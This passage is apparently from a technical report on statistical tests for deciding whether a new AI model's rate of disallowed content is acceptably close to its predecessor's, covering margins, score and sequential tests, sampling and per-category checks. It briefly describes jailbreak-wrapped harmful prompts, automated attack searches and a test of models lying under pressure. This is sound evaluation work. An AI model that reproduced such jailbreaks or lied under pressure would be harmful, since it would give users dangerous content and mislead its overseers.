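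The grades are too broad to serve as a release limit. If the reference system violates the standard in 2% of responses, "Good" covers rates from 1% to 3%, so a candidate could have three times the incumbent's rate and still get the same grade. A tiny increase could also lower a candidate's grade if it crosses a boundary. The top grade has a fixed ceiling, and a rise from 0.01% to 0.09% would not affect it.

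A developer could set a relative margin of 50% by applying the multiple of 1.5 to its own incumbent instead of the reference system. The multiple is reasonable for sorting products into classes, but it is weak support for letting violations rise by half, because MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains the grades by comparison with the state of the art and not by the harm that extra violations do.

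### xAI's ceiling on restricted queries

The December 2025 edition of xAI's safety framework allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry on an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

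Both conditions were fixed ceilings. xAI could have replaced a model that answered 0.1% of restricted queries with one that answered 4.9% and still met the ceiling. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that xAI did not specify whether the ceiling applied with or without jailbreaks. A model could refuse nearly every plain request and still answer most of those that used a jailbreak. The copy on LessWrong calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and points out that xAI did not report whether it had met the one for restricted queries.

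Still, a published ceiling lets outsiders check whether a model meets it. The current framework, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and no longer contains either figure. xAI applies unquantified acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. The framework mentions risk tiers but doesn't give their boundaries. xAI may have kept numerical limits internally, but outsiders can no longer check them.

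That brings xAI closer to common practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, had singled out xAI and the start-up Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

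### The EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) is structurally the closest to a non-inferiority test. It lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model's design and behaviour well, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

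The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other grounds, that would point to a material increase in the risk.

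The web edition, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies benchmarks that measure general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. A lower score counts as safer because a less capable model is less useful to someone planning an attack. A more capable candidate could therefore fail the comparison even if it broke the content policy less often, and a weaker one could meet the benchmark condition even if it broke the policy more often. The risks that every signatory must assess, which include weapons of mass destruction, large cyber-attacks and loss of human control, are also much graver than most disallowed content.

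The Code gives no number for "negligible", and it allows minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk. It also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for uncertainty. A non-inferiority margin allows the candidate to be worse by up to a set amount, but the Code's safety margin reduces that amount, much as using the upper confidence limit instead of the observed difference does. If the tolerated increase is 12.5 and the safety margin is 5, the observed increase must be below 7.5.

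Developers have a reason to seek this status because it exempts them from giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from publishing certain summaries. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among its signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Many large developers have therefore accepted the principle of comparing a new model with one already judged safe, but they have not committed to a numerical margin for disallowed content.

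### Zero margins and required improvement

A developer that wants no increase might set the margin at zero. The upper confidence limit for the increase then has to be below zero, which is the condition for superiority. A candidate as safe as the incumbent would pass only about 2.5% of the time, however many responses the developer graded. With 100,000 responses from each configuration, a candidate would have to halve A's rate to have roughly an 80% chance of passing. With a million, its rate would have to be about a sixth lower than A's.

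In practice, a zero margin requires the new model to improve on the incumbent. That makes sense when the incumbent's rate is already too high, or when the release is meant to fix a known safety fault. The developer can also require a minimum improvement, such as a fall of at least 10%. But a zero margin in every category would block most releases that change only speed or cost, including many harmless ones, and developers would soon look for ways round it.

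### Near-absolute bans

For sexual content involving minors, many people would reject any margin, because the victims get nothing in return for the increase it allows. Samwald and colleagues also name child sexual abuse material among the risks developers should consider.

No large model is likely to meet a literal limit of zero, however. OpenAI's grader flagged live replies in this category from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although some flags may have been mistakes. A developer that applied the ban literally would have to withdraw the incumbent as well. It also couldn't prove compliance. Even if a sample of a million replies contained no violations, the true rate could be nearly 4 per million, or several thousand violations a day on a service that gives a billion responses a day.

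A workable ban on deterioration has to apply to release decisions instead of rates. The developer tolerates no confirmed deterioration, whatever the candidate's other merits. It has people check every flag, requires both configurations to meet a very low ceiling on hard prompts, and stops the release if testing or review reveals a new weakness. The developer should not claim to have shown non-inferiority, because it has no margin and usually too few cases, but it can show how thoroughly it looked for deterioration.

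### The objection that any margin is arbitrary

No calculation can justify choosing a margin of 25% rather than 24%. Statisticians in the drug industry made the same complaint about M2. The complaint is fair, but a developer that refuses to name a margin still tolerates some increase in the disallowed-content rate, and its sample size then determines how large an increase.

The choice of margin is also more constrained than the objection suggests. For mild content, reasonable people could defend allowing a 10% or 25% increase in the rate, but hardly a tripling. The harm calculation at least shows what they would have to believe to justify a given margin. A developer can report whether its decision would change with a margin half or twice as large.

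### Fixing the margin before the results

A margin means little if the developer picks it after seeing the results. When samples of 100,000 responses contained 50 violations for A and 55 for B, the upper confidence limit on the difference was about 25 per 100,000. A developer that then announced a margin of 26 would pass B, and could pass any other candidate the same way. The 2.5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing a candidate whose true difference equals the margin holds only if the data did not influence the margin. The COBALT investigators could have concluded non-inferiority in their heart-attack trial by raising the margin from 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points if they had not fixed it in advance.

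Exceptions added afterwards have the same effect. xAI wrote that Grok Code Fast 1's results on MASK posed no serious concern because it did not expect people to use this coding model widely as a general assistant. According to the critique on LessWrong, xAI's criterion for MASK had no exception for coding models. Such an exception might be reasonable, but xAI should have written it into the criterion before testing the model.

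Pre-registration means recording the plan, with a date, before anyone sees the candidate's results. For a model release, the record should include the margin for each category and whether it is a difference or a ratio. It should also include the prompts or the period of traffic, the versions of the policy and the grader, the sample size, the confidence level, and what happens if the candidate fails. Whoever sets the margin can use the incumbent's past rates but should not use the candidate's violation rate or quality score.

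A developer may have a good reason to change its plan, such as a fault in the grader. It can still revise its margin before it looks at the outcomes, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. If it changes the margin after seeing the results, it should run a new test on fresh responses. The EU Code already calls for a changelog with reasons, a version number and a date whenever a developer updates its safety framework. A similar log for margins would show outsiders whether a developer changed its margin just before a candidate passed.

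## Testing a rate against the margin

Once the margin is on record, the developer grades a sample of responses from each configuration and compares the confidence interval for the increase with the margin. If even the lower limit is above the margin, the candidate is worse than the developer agreed to tolerate. If the margin falls inside the interval, the developer can grade more responses, but only under a rule it fixed beforehand. The right way to calculate the interval depends on how the developer collected the responses. (The calculations below assume that the grader's labels are correct.)

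### The score test for a difference

The intervals in the earlier examples estimated chance variation from the observed rates. But a non-inferiority test has to measure how surprising the data would be if the candidate were exactly at the margin, so it is more consistent to estimate the variation under that assumption. Conor Farrington and Godfrey Manning published a test of this kind in 1990. Its statistic, as SAS's *The POWER Procedure* writes it out with slightly different symbols, is

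z = (p̂B − p̂A − M) / √[ p̃A(1 − p̃A)/nA + p̃B(1 − p̃B)/nB ].

Here p̂A and p̂B are the observed violation rates, nA and nB are the numbers of graded responses, and M is the margin. p̃A and p̃B are the rates that best fit the data among all pairs exactly M apart. A candidate passes if z is below −1.96. If the candidate is at the margin, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it passes about 2.5% of the time.

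In the earlier example, A had 500 violations in a million responses, B had 550 in another million, and the margin was 12.5 per 100,000. The best-fitting rates that are 12.5 apart are 46.7 and 59.2 per 100,000. They give a standard error of 3.25, so z = (5 − 12.5) / 3.25 = −2.3 and B passes. With 50 and 55 violations in 100,000 responses each, z is −0.73 and the result is inconclusive.

### Ratios and very small counts

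For a relative margin, let R be the highest ratio the developer will tolerate, such as 1.25. The statistic becomes

z = (p̂B − R × p̂A) / √[ p̃B(1 − p̃B)/nB + R² × p̃A(1 − p̃A)/nA ],

where p̃A and p̃B are now the best-fitting pair with p̃B equal to R times p̃A. For 500 and 550 violations in a million responses each, z is −2.07. B passes again, but more narrowly, although both margins allow 62.5 per 100,000 when A's rate is 50. The ratio test has to allow for uncertainty about A's rate, because if A's true rate is below 50, the limit for B is lower too.

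Both tests rely on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate in small samples. *Binomial two arm trial design and analysis*, a guide to the R package gsDesign, reports simulations of a small trial in which a test meant to err 2.5% of the time erred 2.85% of the time. That excess is tolerable, but the approximation can be much worse when there are only a handful of violations, and an exact calculation is then safer.

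The exact test for a ratio is simple when violations are rare and the two samples are the same size. If B's true rate is 1.25 times A's, each violation in the combined samples comes from B with probability 1.25/2.25, or 5/9. Given the total number of violations, the p-value is the probability that B would have no more of them than it did. If A has 4 violations and B has 3, the p-value is 0.38. If A has 5 and B has none, it is (4/9)⁵, or 0.017, and B passes. With fewer than five violations in total, B cannot pass. Fisher's exact test, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, is essentially the same calculation with a ratio of 1.

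### Both configurations on the same prompts

Offline, a developer can give both configurations the same prompts, so that each prompt yields a pair of labels. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, used this design to study a way of making models faster. Their models are mixtures of experts, which process each fragment of text with a few of many small subnetworks, and a server can save time by running fewer of them. The researchers gave the original and the faster version of Qwen1.5-MoE the same 472 harmful requests, wrapped in a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. Their published figures imply these counts:

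| | Faster version harmful | Faster version safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Original harmful** | 206 | 14 |
| **Original safe** | 101 | 151 |

The harmful share rose from 46.6% to 65.0% because the label changed on 115 prompts, 101 to harmful and 14 from harmful to not harmful. McNemar's test checks whether such changes split evenly between the two directions, as they would on average if the versions were equally safe. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

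Some labels change between runs of the same model. The researchers reran the original Qwen1.5-MoE with the prompts in a different order, and 9 answers changed from safe to harmful while 11 changed from harmful to safe, because calculations on batches of requests are not exactly reproducible. A developer that treated every newly harmful answer as a regression would have found 9 regressions in an unchanged model.

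McNemar's test can only detect a difference. To test against a margin, the usual choice is a method that Tango published in 1998. If f of n prompts change from safe to harmful and g change from harmful to safe, the statistic is

z = (f − g − nM) / √[ n(2q + M(1 − M)) ],

where q is the best-fitting share of changes from harmful to safe, assuming that the true increase is M. Tango's interval contains every increase that this test would not reject.

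Potraghloo and colleagues then ran a full non-inferiority test, which is rare for harmful answers. They tested their repair, which runs all the experts at the start of each answer. Before generating any responses, they fixed a plan for 889 new requests with a margin of 3 percentage points. A model would pass if the upper end of the 90% Tango interval for the increase in its harmful-answer rate was below that margin. A 90% interval allows a 5% error rate instead of 2.5%. The repaired versions of Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE passed, with increases of 0.6 and 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed with an increase of 2.6 points because the upper end of its interval was above the margin. It gave 23 more harmful answers than the original, which would put the upper end at about 3.6 points even if no answer had changed from harmful to safe. The researchers chose the margin before this test, but after seeing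 results for two models on other prompts.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. In the table, the standard error of the increase is about 2.1 points. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 472 prompts, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points, and each version would have needed around 1,070 prompts to match the paired result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide by an Anthropic researcher, recommends pairing wherever practical because models tend to agree on which questions are hard.

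The saving from pairing is less certain in ordinary traffic. Suppose each configuration violates the policy in 50 of the same 100,000 conversations. If both violate it in 25 of the same conversations, pairing halves the variance of the difference. If they overlap in only 5, pairing reduces the variance by a tenth. A live A/B test can't be paired this way, because each user gets only one configuration. A developer that has pairs but analyses them as separate samples usually gets an interval that is too wide, which makes a safe candidate harder to release but doesn't make a bad one easier to release.

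### Replies that are not independent

All of these tests assume that each response, or each pair, is independent of the rest, but replies from the same conversation usually are not. A user who has talked a model into writing gore will probably ask for more, so one conversation may contain ten violations while thousands contain none.

If a developer grades m replies from each conversation, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of about

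1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the labels of two replies in one conversation. For rare violations, ρ is close to the probability that another reply in a conversation breaks the policy, given that one reply did. With five replies per conversation and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 900,000 replies are worth about as much as 500,000 independent ones.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Suppose a configuration always fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and never on the others. If the developer samples ten answers to each prompt and treats them as 10,000 independent responses, the calculated standard error of the 5% rate is 0.22 points. The correct figure is 0.69 points, because the extra answers add no information. Repeated answers usually add some information, since most prompts fail only some of the time. In a case Miller analyzes, where difficulty is spread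 evenly across prompts, a second answer to each prompt removes a third of the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. New prompts are therefore usually a better use of the grading budget than more answers to old ones.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, would also make repeated answers agree more often. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between questions. A release test should use the temperature that users will get.

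The correction is to treat the conversation, or the prompt with all its repeats, as the unit. If dᵢ is 1 when only the candidate's reply breaks the policy, −1 when only the incumbent's does and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the average over all n pairs, then the standard error of d̄ is

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over conversations of (Σ within the conversation of (dᵢ − d̄))² ].

Adding up the differences within each conversation before squaring accounts for their correlation. Miller compared standard errors with and without this kind of correction on evaluations of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, so the questions gave roughly the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

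A developer can also resample whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a candidate at the margin passes about 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. The corrections are decades old, and software such as *evalci* (2026) now applies them to language model evaluations.

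The easiest way to avoid the problem is to grade one reply per conversation and, if possible, one conversation per user.

### How many responses to grade

The sample size follows from two requirements. Let d be the candidate's true increase, let both samples contain n responses, and let s be the standard error of the observed difference. To pass at a one-sided level of 0.025, the observed difference has to be below M − 1.96s. Chance pushes the observed difference above d + 0.84s only 20% of the time. The candidate therefore has an 80% chance of passing if

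d + 0.84s = M − 1.96s, or M − d = 2.80s.

Since s² is [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / n, where pA and pB are the true rates, solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (M − d)².

Julious and Campbell, in *Sample sizes for Parallel Group Clinical Trials with Binary Data*, cover such calculations for non-inferiority and other aims.

For ordinary traffic, suppose both configurations have a true rate of 0.05% and the margin is a quarter of that, or 0.0125 percentage points. Then

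n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.000125² ≈ 502,000,

so the developer has to grade about 500,000 responses from each configuration. For a challenge set on which both fail 5% of the time, with a margin of two points,

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,860,

and the Farrington–Manning test needs slightly more, about 1,900. The challenge set is so much cheaper because failures on it are a hundred times as common and the margin is larger relative to the rate.

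These figures are for a candidate that is exactly as safe as the incumbent. In the table, A's rate stays at 50 per 100,000 and the margin at 12.5, while B's true rate varies.

| B's true rate | Responses needed from each |
|---|---|
| 10% lower than A's | 240,000 |
| The same as A's | 500,000 |
| 10% higher | 1.5 million |
| 20% higher | 14 million |

If a candidate's true disallowed-content rate exceeds the baseline rate by most of the margin, the candidate is within the limit, but showing this takes a very large sample. A developer that expects its releases to be slightly worse than the baseline should account for this when choosing a sample size.

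When violations are rare and the margin is r times the incumbent's rate, the sample must be large enough for the incumbent to produce about 15.7/r² violations, whatever its rate is. This is about 250 violations for a 25% margin and 1,570 for a 10% margin. The figure of 500,000 responses is based on a margin that is a known difference of 12.5 violations per 100,000 responses. If the limit is instead a ratio and the developer has to estimate the incumbent's rate from the same sample, the test needs about 315 violations, or 630,000 responses.

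Published samples are smaller than this for most categories. Williams and colleagues, who weren't running non-inferiority tests, analysed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. At GPT-5.2's live rates, a known difference equal to a 25% margin would require about 280,000 replies from each model for sexual content, 450,000 for harassment and 5 million for self-harm. Even with 700,000 replies from each model, sexual content and harassment would be the only testable categories of the nine that OpenAI also covers with hard prompts.

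On a challenge set, pairing can further reduce the number of prompts needed. If half of each configuration's failures are on prompts that both fail, the two configurations get different labels on 5% of the prompts, and about 980 prompts are enough for the two-point margin.

A much smaller sample is usually chosen to detect a large difference. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) calculated that it needed 197 risky conversations per model to compare each model with and without an added safety layer. That sample gives 80% power to detect an effect equivalent to a change from 50% to 60%, or from 5% to about 10%. It may be enough to test a safety layer meant to make a large improvement, but it would be far too small to show that a 5% failure rate had risen by less than two percentage points.

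### When the sample contains no violations

By the rule of three, if n responses contain no violations, the true rate is probably below 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That probability drops to 5% when np is about 3. At the stricter 2.5% level used in the tests above, the bound becomes 3.7/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. Ruling out a violation rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 prompts with no violations. Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security company, also calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates. If 520 prompts produce no violations, the odds in favour of a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% improve by a factor of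 about 14. For 0.05% against 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, so the same result provides almost no help in distinguishing rates that low.

Two samples with no violations can't test a relative margin, because they are consistent with any ratio between the two rates. They can still satisfy an absolute margin. With a margin of 12.5 per 100,000, the candidate passes the Farrington–Manning test if both configurations have no violations in about 31,000 responses each. But that margin would be far too loose for such a rare category, as it was for extremism.

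The rule of three also assumes that the developer would notice a single violation. Williams and colleagues were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet defined, and assumed that their audit would find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 2.9 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 by the rule of three.

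### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Most of the 500,000 responses in the first calculation would come from harmless conversations about recipes or spreadsheets. The developer can save money by grading more of the conversations in which violations are likely, and then reducing their weight in the result. If p(x) is the share of ordinary traffic that conversation x represents, q(x) is its probability of selection in each draw, and y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then the estimated rate from n draws is

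r̂ = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × yᵢ.

The estimate is right on average for any sampling scheme that gives every conversation some chance of selection.

Suppose a classifier marks 2% of conversations as risky, and these contain 80% of the violations. If the overall violation rate is 50 per 100,000, the rate is 2% in the risky group and about 10 per 100,000 elsewhere. The best plan takes about 22% of the sample from the risky group. It needs about 160,000 responses from each configuration instead of 500,000, as long as the candidate's violations are distributed in the same way. Taking 90% of the sample from the risky group would be worse than ordinary random sampling, because too few responses would remain to measure the rate elsewhere.

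Social media companies already use weighted sampling to measure harmful content. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains its use for videos that break YouTube's rules. Meta samples more views from parts of its service where violations are more common, and reports ranges such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000 for adult nudity and sexual activity. Pinterest has used a similar system daily for over a year, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Its risk scores guide the sampling but are not used as labels, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Williams and colleagues suggest using weighted sampling in deployment simulation to reach rarer failures.

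To compare models, the developer should score each conversation only up to the user's last message, so that the score can't depend on which configuration replies. Both configurations can then answer the same weighted sample. The analysis should use the weighted difference for each conversation, because the plain counts in McNemar's test would give risky conversations too much influence. Weighted sampling also makes the estimate less precise when violations occur in conversations that seemed ordinary. In the example, one violation in an ordinary conversation counts as much as 14 in risky ones. If the candidate has a new fault in conversations about recipes, the estimate will include it, but with a wide interval.

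A developer can oversample risky replies instead of risky conversations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered open models to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from those versions, and reweighted each answer by its probability under the original model. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has. It estimates how often one prompt leads to a harmful answer, so the developer would still need a representative sample of prompts to get a rate for a whole service.

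*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes another shortcut: calibrate an automatic score against reliable labels once, then estimate the rate in each arm of an experiment from the scores alone. This saves labelling every arm, but it is riskier in a non-inferiority test. If the candidate's violations look different from those used in the calibration, the score could miss them and make the candidate appear safer than it is.

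### Repeated looks during a staged rollout

During a staged rollout, a developer gives the candidate to a growing share of users and checks the results at each stage. Every check is another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck. If the developer tests at five evenly spaced points and accepts the candidate the first time z falls below −1.96, a candidate exactly at the margin passes about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

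Drug trials that check results more than once divide the permitted error among the planned checks. The Lan–DeMets version of the O'Brien–Fleming rule allows very little error at early checks. With one check halfway and one at the end, the candidate needs a p-value below about 0.0015 at the halfway point, or below about 0.0245 at the end. The final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without the early check. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (2025) uses this rule in the design of non-inferiority cancer trials with two analyses.

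If the developer wants to look after every violation, it can use a sequential test of the kind that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For a margin of 25%, with equal numbers of graded responses from both configurations, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 0.9 for each violation by the candidate and by 1.125 for each violation by the incumbent.
3. Declare the candidate non-inferior if the score reaches 40.
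4. Stop the rollout if the score falls to 1/40.

The score is a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the data fit two equally safe configurations than a candidate 25% worse than the incumbent. If the candidate's true rate is at or above the margin, the score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, so the chance of wrongly passing the candidate is at most 2.5%, however often the developer checks the score. The chance of stopping a candidate that is at least as safe as the incumbent is also at most 2.5%.

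At A's rate of 50 per 100,000, an equally safe candidate would typically pass after about 600,000 graded responses from each configuration, close to the 630,000 for a fixed sample. The saving is larger if the candidate's rate is twice the incumbent's, because the score would typically fall to 1/40 after about 80,000 responses from each. But if the candidate is about 10% worse than the incumbent, the score could stay between the two limits for a very long time. The developer should set a maximum sample in advance and keep the incumbent if the score hasn't reached 40 by then.

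The two samples must come from the same period and from comparable users. If the candidate goes to employees first and the incumbent's sample comes from the public, no sequential correction will make the comparison fair. One conversation with ten violations could change the score a lot, so the developer should count at most one graded reply per user.

### A Bayesian version

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the candidate is within the margin. The developer starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate seems before the test, and updates it with the data. For a single rate, a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). After K violations in N responses, it becomes Beta(K + ½, N − K + ½), with an average of (K + ½)/(N + 1). Williams and colleagues used this average for their forecasts, partly because it is never exactly zero.

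With independent Jeffreys priors and the same margin of 12.5 per 100,000, the probability that B is within the margin is about 99% if A has 500 violations and B has 550 in a million responses each. It is about 77% if they have 50 and 55 in 100,000 each. A rule that requires 97.5% would approve B only in the larger sample, as the score test does. The probability makes the smaller sample's result easier to act on, because a manager can see that releasing B means accepting roughly a one in four chance that its violation rate exceeds A's by more than the margin.

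The choice of prior matters most when violations are few. With no violations in N responses, the upper 97.5% limit is about 2.5/N under the Jeffreys prior and 3.7/N under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. A prior that assumes new releases are usually about as safe as old ones would let a developer approve a release with fewer responses, but OpenAI's data give little support for that assumption. Williams and colleagues report 27 comparisons between successive models for disallowed content, and the live rate rose by more than a quarter in 10 of them. Some of those increases reflect small counts or changes in what users asked, but a prior that made such increases very unlikely would be too optimistic.

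Bayesian methods don't remove the problem of repeated looks either. The posterior probability of non-inferiority on any given day is correct if the prior is, but a developer that releases as soon as that probability exceeds 97.5% will still approve candidates at the margin more than 2.5% of the time. To keep that error rate to 2.5%, the developer has to simulate its stopping rule before the rollout and raise the threshold as needed.

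## Many categories and many releases

A developer with 12 categories of disallowed content runs 12 non-inferiority tests before each release. Testing many categories makes it harder for a safe candidate to pass, but over many releases the small increases that the tests permit can build up, so that an unsafe candidate can pass.

### When every category has to pass

Suppose the developer releases a candidate only if it is non-inferior in all 12 categories. The developer can then keep every test at the full 2.5% level, without the usual correction for multiple tests. A candidate that is exactly at the margin in one category has to pass that category's test to be released, and it passes only about 2.5% of the time, whatever the results in the other 11. Statisticians call this intersection-union testing.

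Requiring a candidate to pass the test in every category can lead a developer to reject good candidates. If a candidate is as safe as the incumbent in all 12 categories, and the tests are independent with 90% power each, it passes all of them with a probability of 0.9¹², or about 28%. The developer would reject nearly three out of four such candidates.

A developer can raise the chance of passing all 12 tests by giving each one more power. For an 80% chance, the developer divides the permitted 20% risk of failure by 12 and designs each test for about 98.3% power. This takes roughly 2.1 times as many graded responses as 80% power does. If the developer tests all categories on the same responses, the rarest category determines the sample size. At GPT-5.2's live rate for self-harm, a single test with a 25% margin needed about 5 million responses from each configuration. The same test would need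 nearly 11 million as one of 12.

A developer might instead let a candidate fail one of the 12 tests. With 90% power for each test, an equally safe candidate would pass about 66% of the time. But a candidate could also pass with any increase in the rate of extremist content, even a tripling, if it passed the other 11 tests.

### Spotify's decision rule

Companies that run many A/B tests face the same problem. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses. Its basic version recommends releasing a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. In one example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, because people might listen to more music only by giving up podcasts.

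Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections. With S success metrics, a useless change has S chances to look good, so Spotify tests each one at the level α/S, where α is the permitted error rate. It tests each guardrail at the full α. With G guardrails, a good change can fail in G + 1 ways (on any one of the guardrails, or by showing no success on any success metric), so Spotify designs every test for a power of 1 − β/(G + 1), where β is the permitted risk of rejecting a good change.

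Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this with five success metrics and five guardrails, aiming to release a good change 80% of the time. With independent metrics and no correction, the rule led to a release only 26% of the time. Dividing α among all the tests, as many companies do, raised this to 32%, and Spotify's correction raised it to 86%. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the three figures were 62%, 76% and 95%. The correction therefore requires more data than necessary when metrics are strongly correlated. This probably matters little for disallowed content, because violations in different categories mostly come from different conversations, so chance affects each category's count separately.

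Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse or if a check on the experiment itself fails, such as a check that users were split between the groups in the planned proportions. The test for whether a metric got worse needs no margin, so Spotify can apply it to extra metrics automatically. It resembles OpenAI's Fisher test for GPT-5.6, except that Spotify corrects for the number of such tests. The researchers acknowledge that this test is a weaker standard than non-inferiority, but they accept it for some metrics because choosing a margin for each would burden the teams that run experiments.

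Applying both a non-inferiority test and a test for deterioration to one guardrail can make the margin irrelevant. With a very large sample, a candidate can be non-inferior but still significantly worse, and it then fails the full rule. Schultzberg and colleagues see this as protection against margins that are too wide. But a developer that chose its margin carefully could use less and less of it as it collected more data.

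They also report that teams hesitate to include some metrics as guardrails because they require too large a sample. If managers still consider those metrics in their decisions, the risk of a wrong decision is the same, but nobody has calculated it. A developer that leaves self-harm out of its formal tests because violations are rare would be in this position.

### Averages that hide a local increase

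Combining the categories into one rate would require far fewer responses, but a common category would dominate the total. The nine live rates for GPT-5.2 given earlier add up to about 225 per 100,000 replies. The more than fivefold rise in extremism with GPT-5.4 added less than 2% to that total, so it would barely have affected a test of the total with a 10% margin.

Rates in different categories can also move in opposite directions. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search for prompts that draw harmful answers from Google's Gemma models. The overall share of successful attacks fell from 19% to 12% between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. It fell from 47% to 2% for cybercrime but rose from 17% to 53% for misinformation. The study can't establish that this rise is real, because it had only three runs per model and the results varied widely between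 runs. It does illustrate how the average could improve while one category gets much worse.

Some evidence supports using a single measure for all categories. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of 16 models and found that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses other kinds too. After ten answers to each prompt, one common factor explained 73% of the variation. But this result describes differences among models from several companies. It is a poor reason to stop testing categories separately, because an update to one model can still weaken refusals in a single category.

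The same study shows that a developer can't assume English is either the safest or the least safe language. It tested 61 configurations with harmful requests in ten languages. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fits earlier work suggesting that models would be least safe in languages with little training data. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 35% of the English requests and 19% of the Bengali ones.

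Suppose an incumbent violates the policy in 50 of every 100,000 responses in each language. A candidate lowers the rate to 45 for most users but triples it to 150 in a language that accounts for 2% of traffic. The overall rate falls to about 47, so the candidate can pass a test of the overall rate, even one that requires an improvement.

Over-refusal can also differ by language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions whose refusals had been largely removed. They measured how much safety training reduced unsafe answers, and how often a grader preferred the stripped version's answer when a harmless question touched on a sensitive subject. In most of the five non-English languages tested, users lost more helpfulness than English speakers, and many also got weaker protection. In Chinese, protection was close to the English level, but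 the loss of helpfulness was usually larger. The samples were small, with 100 questions per language from each of three test sets, and the stripped models only approximate models without safety training. Still, the results suggest breaking down both guardrails by language.

Age groups raise a similar problem. OpenAI places extra restrictions on sexual content and gore in ChatGPT for users it believes may be under 18. If those restrictions stopped working after an update, the disallowed-content rate for all users might barely change. The company's tests on hard prompts leave out system-level safeguards, so they wouldn't detect the failure either. A developer needs a separate rate for teenagers, measured with the safeguards on and graded under the stricter policy.

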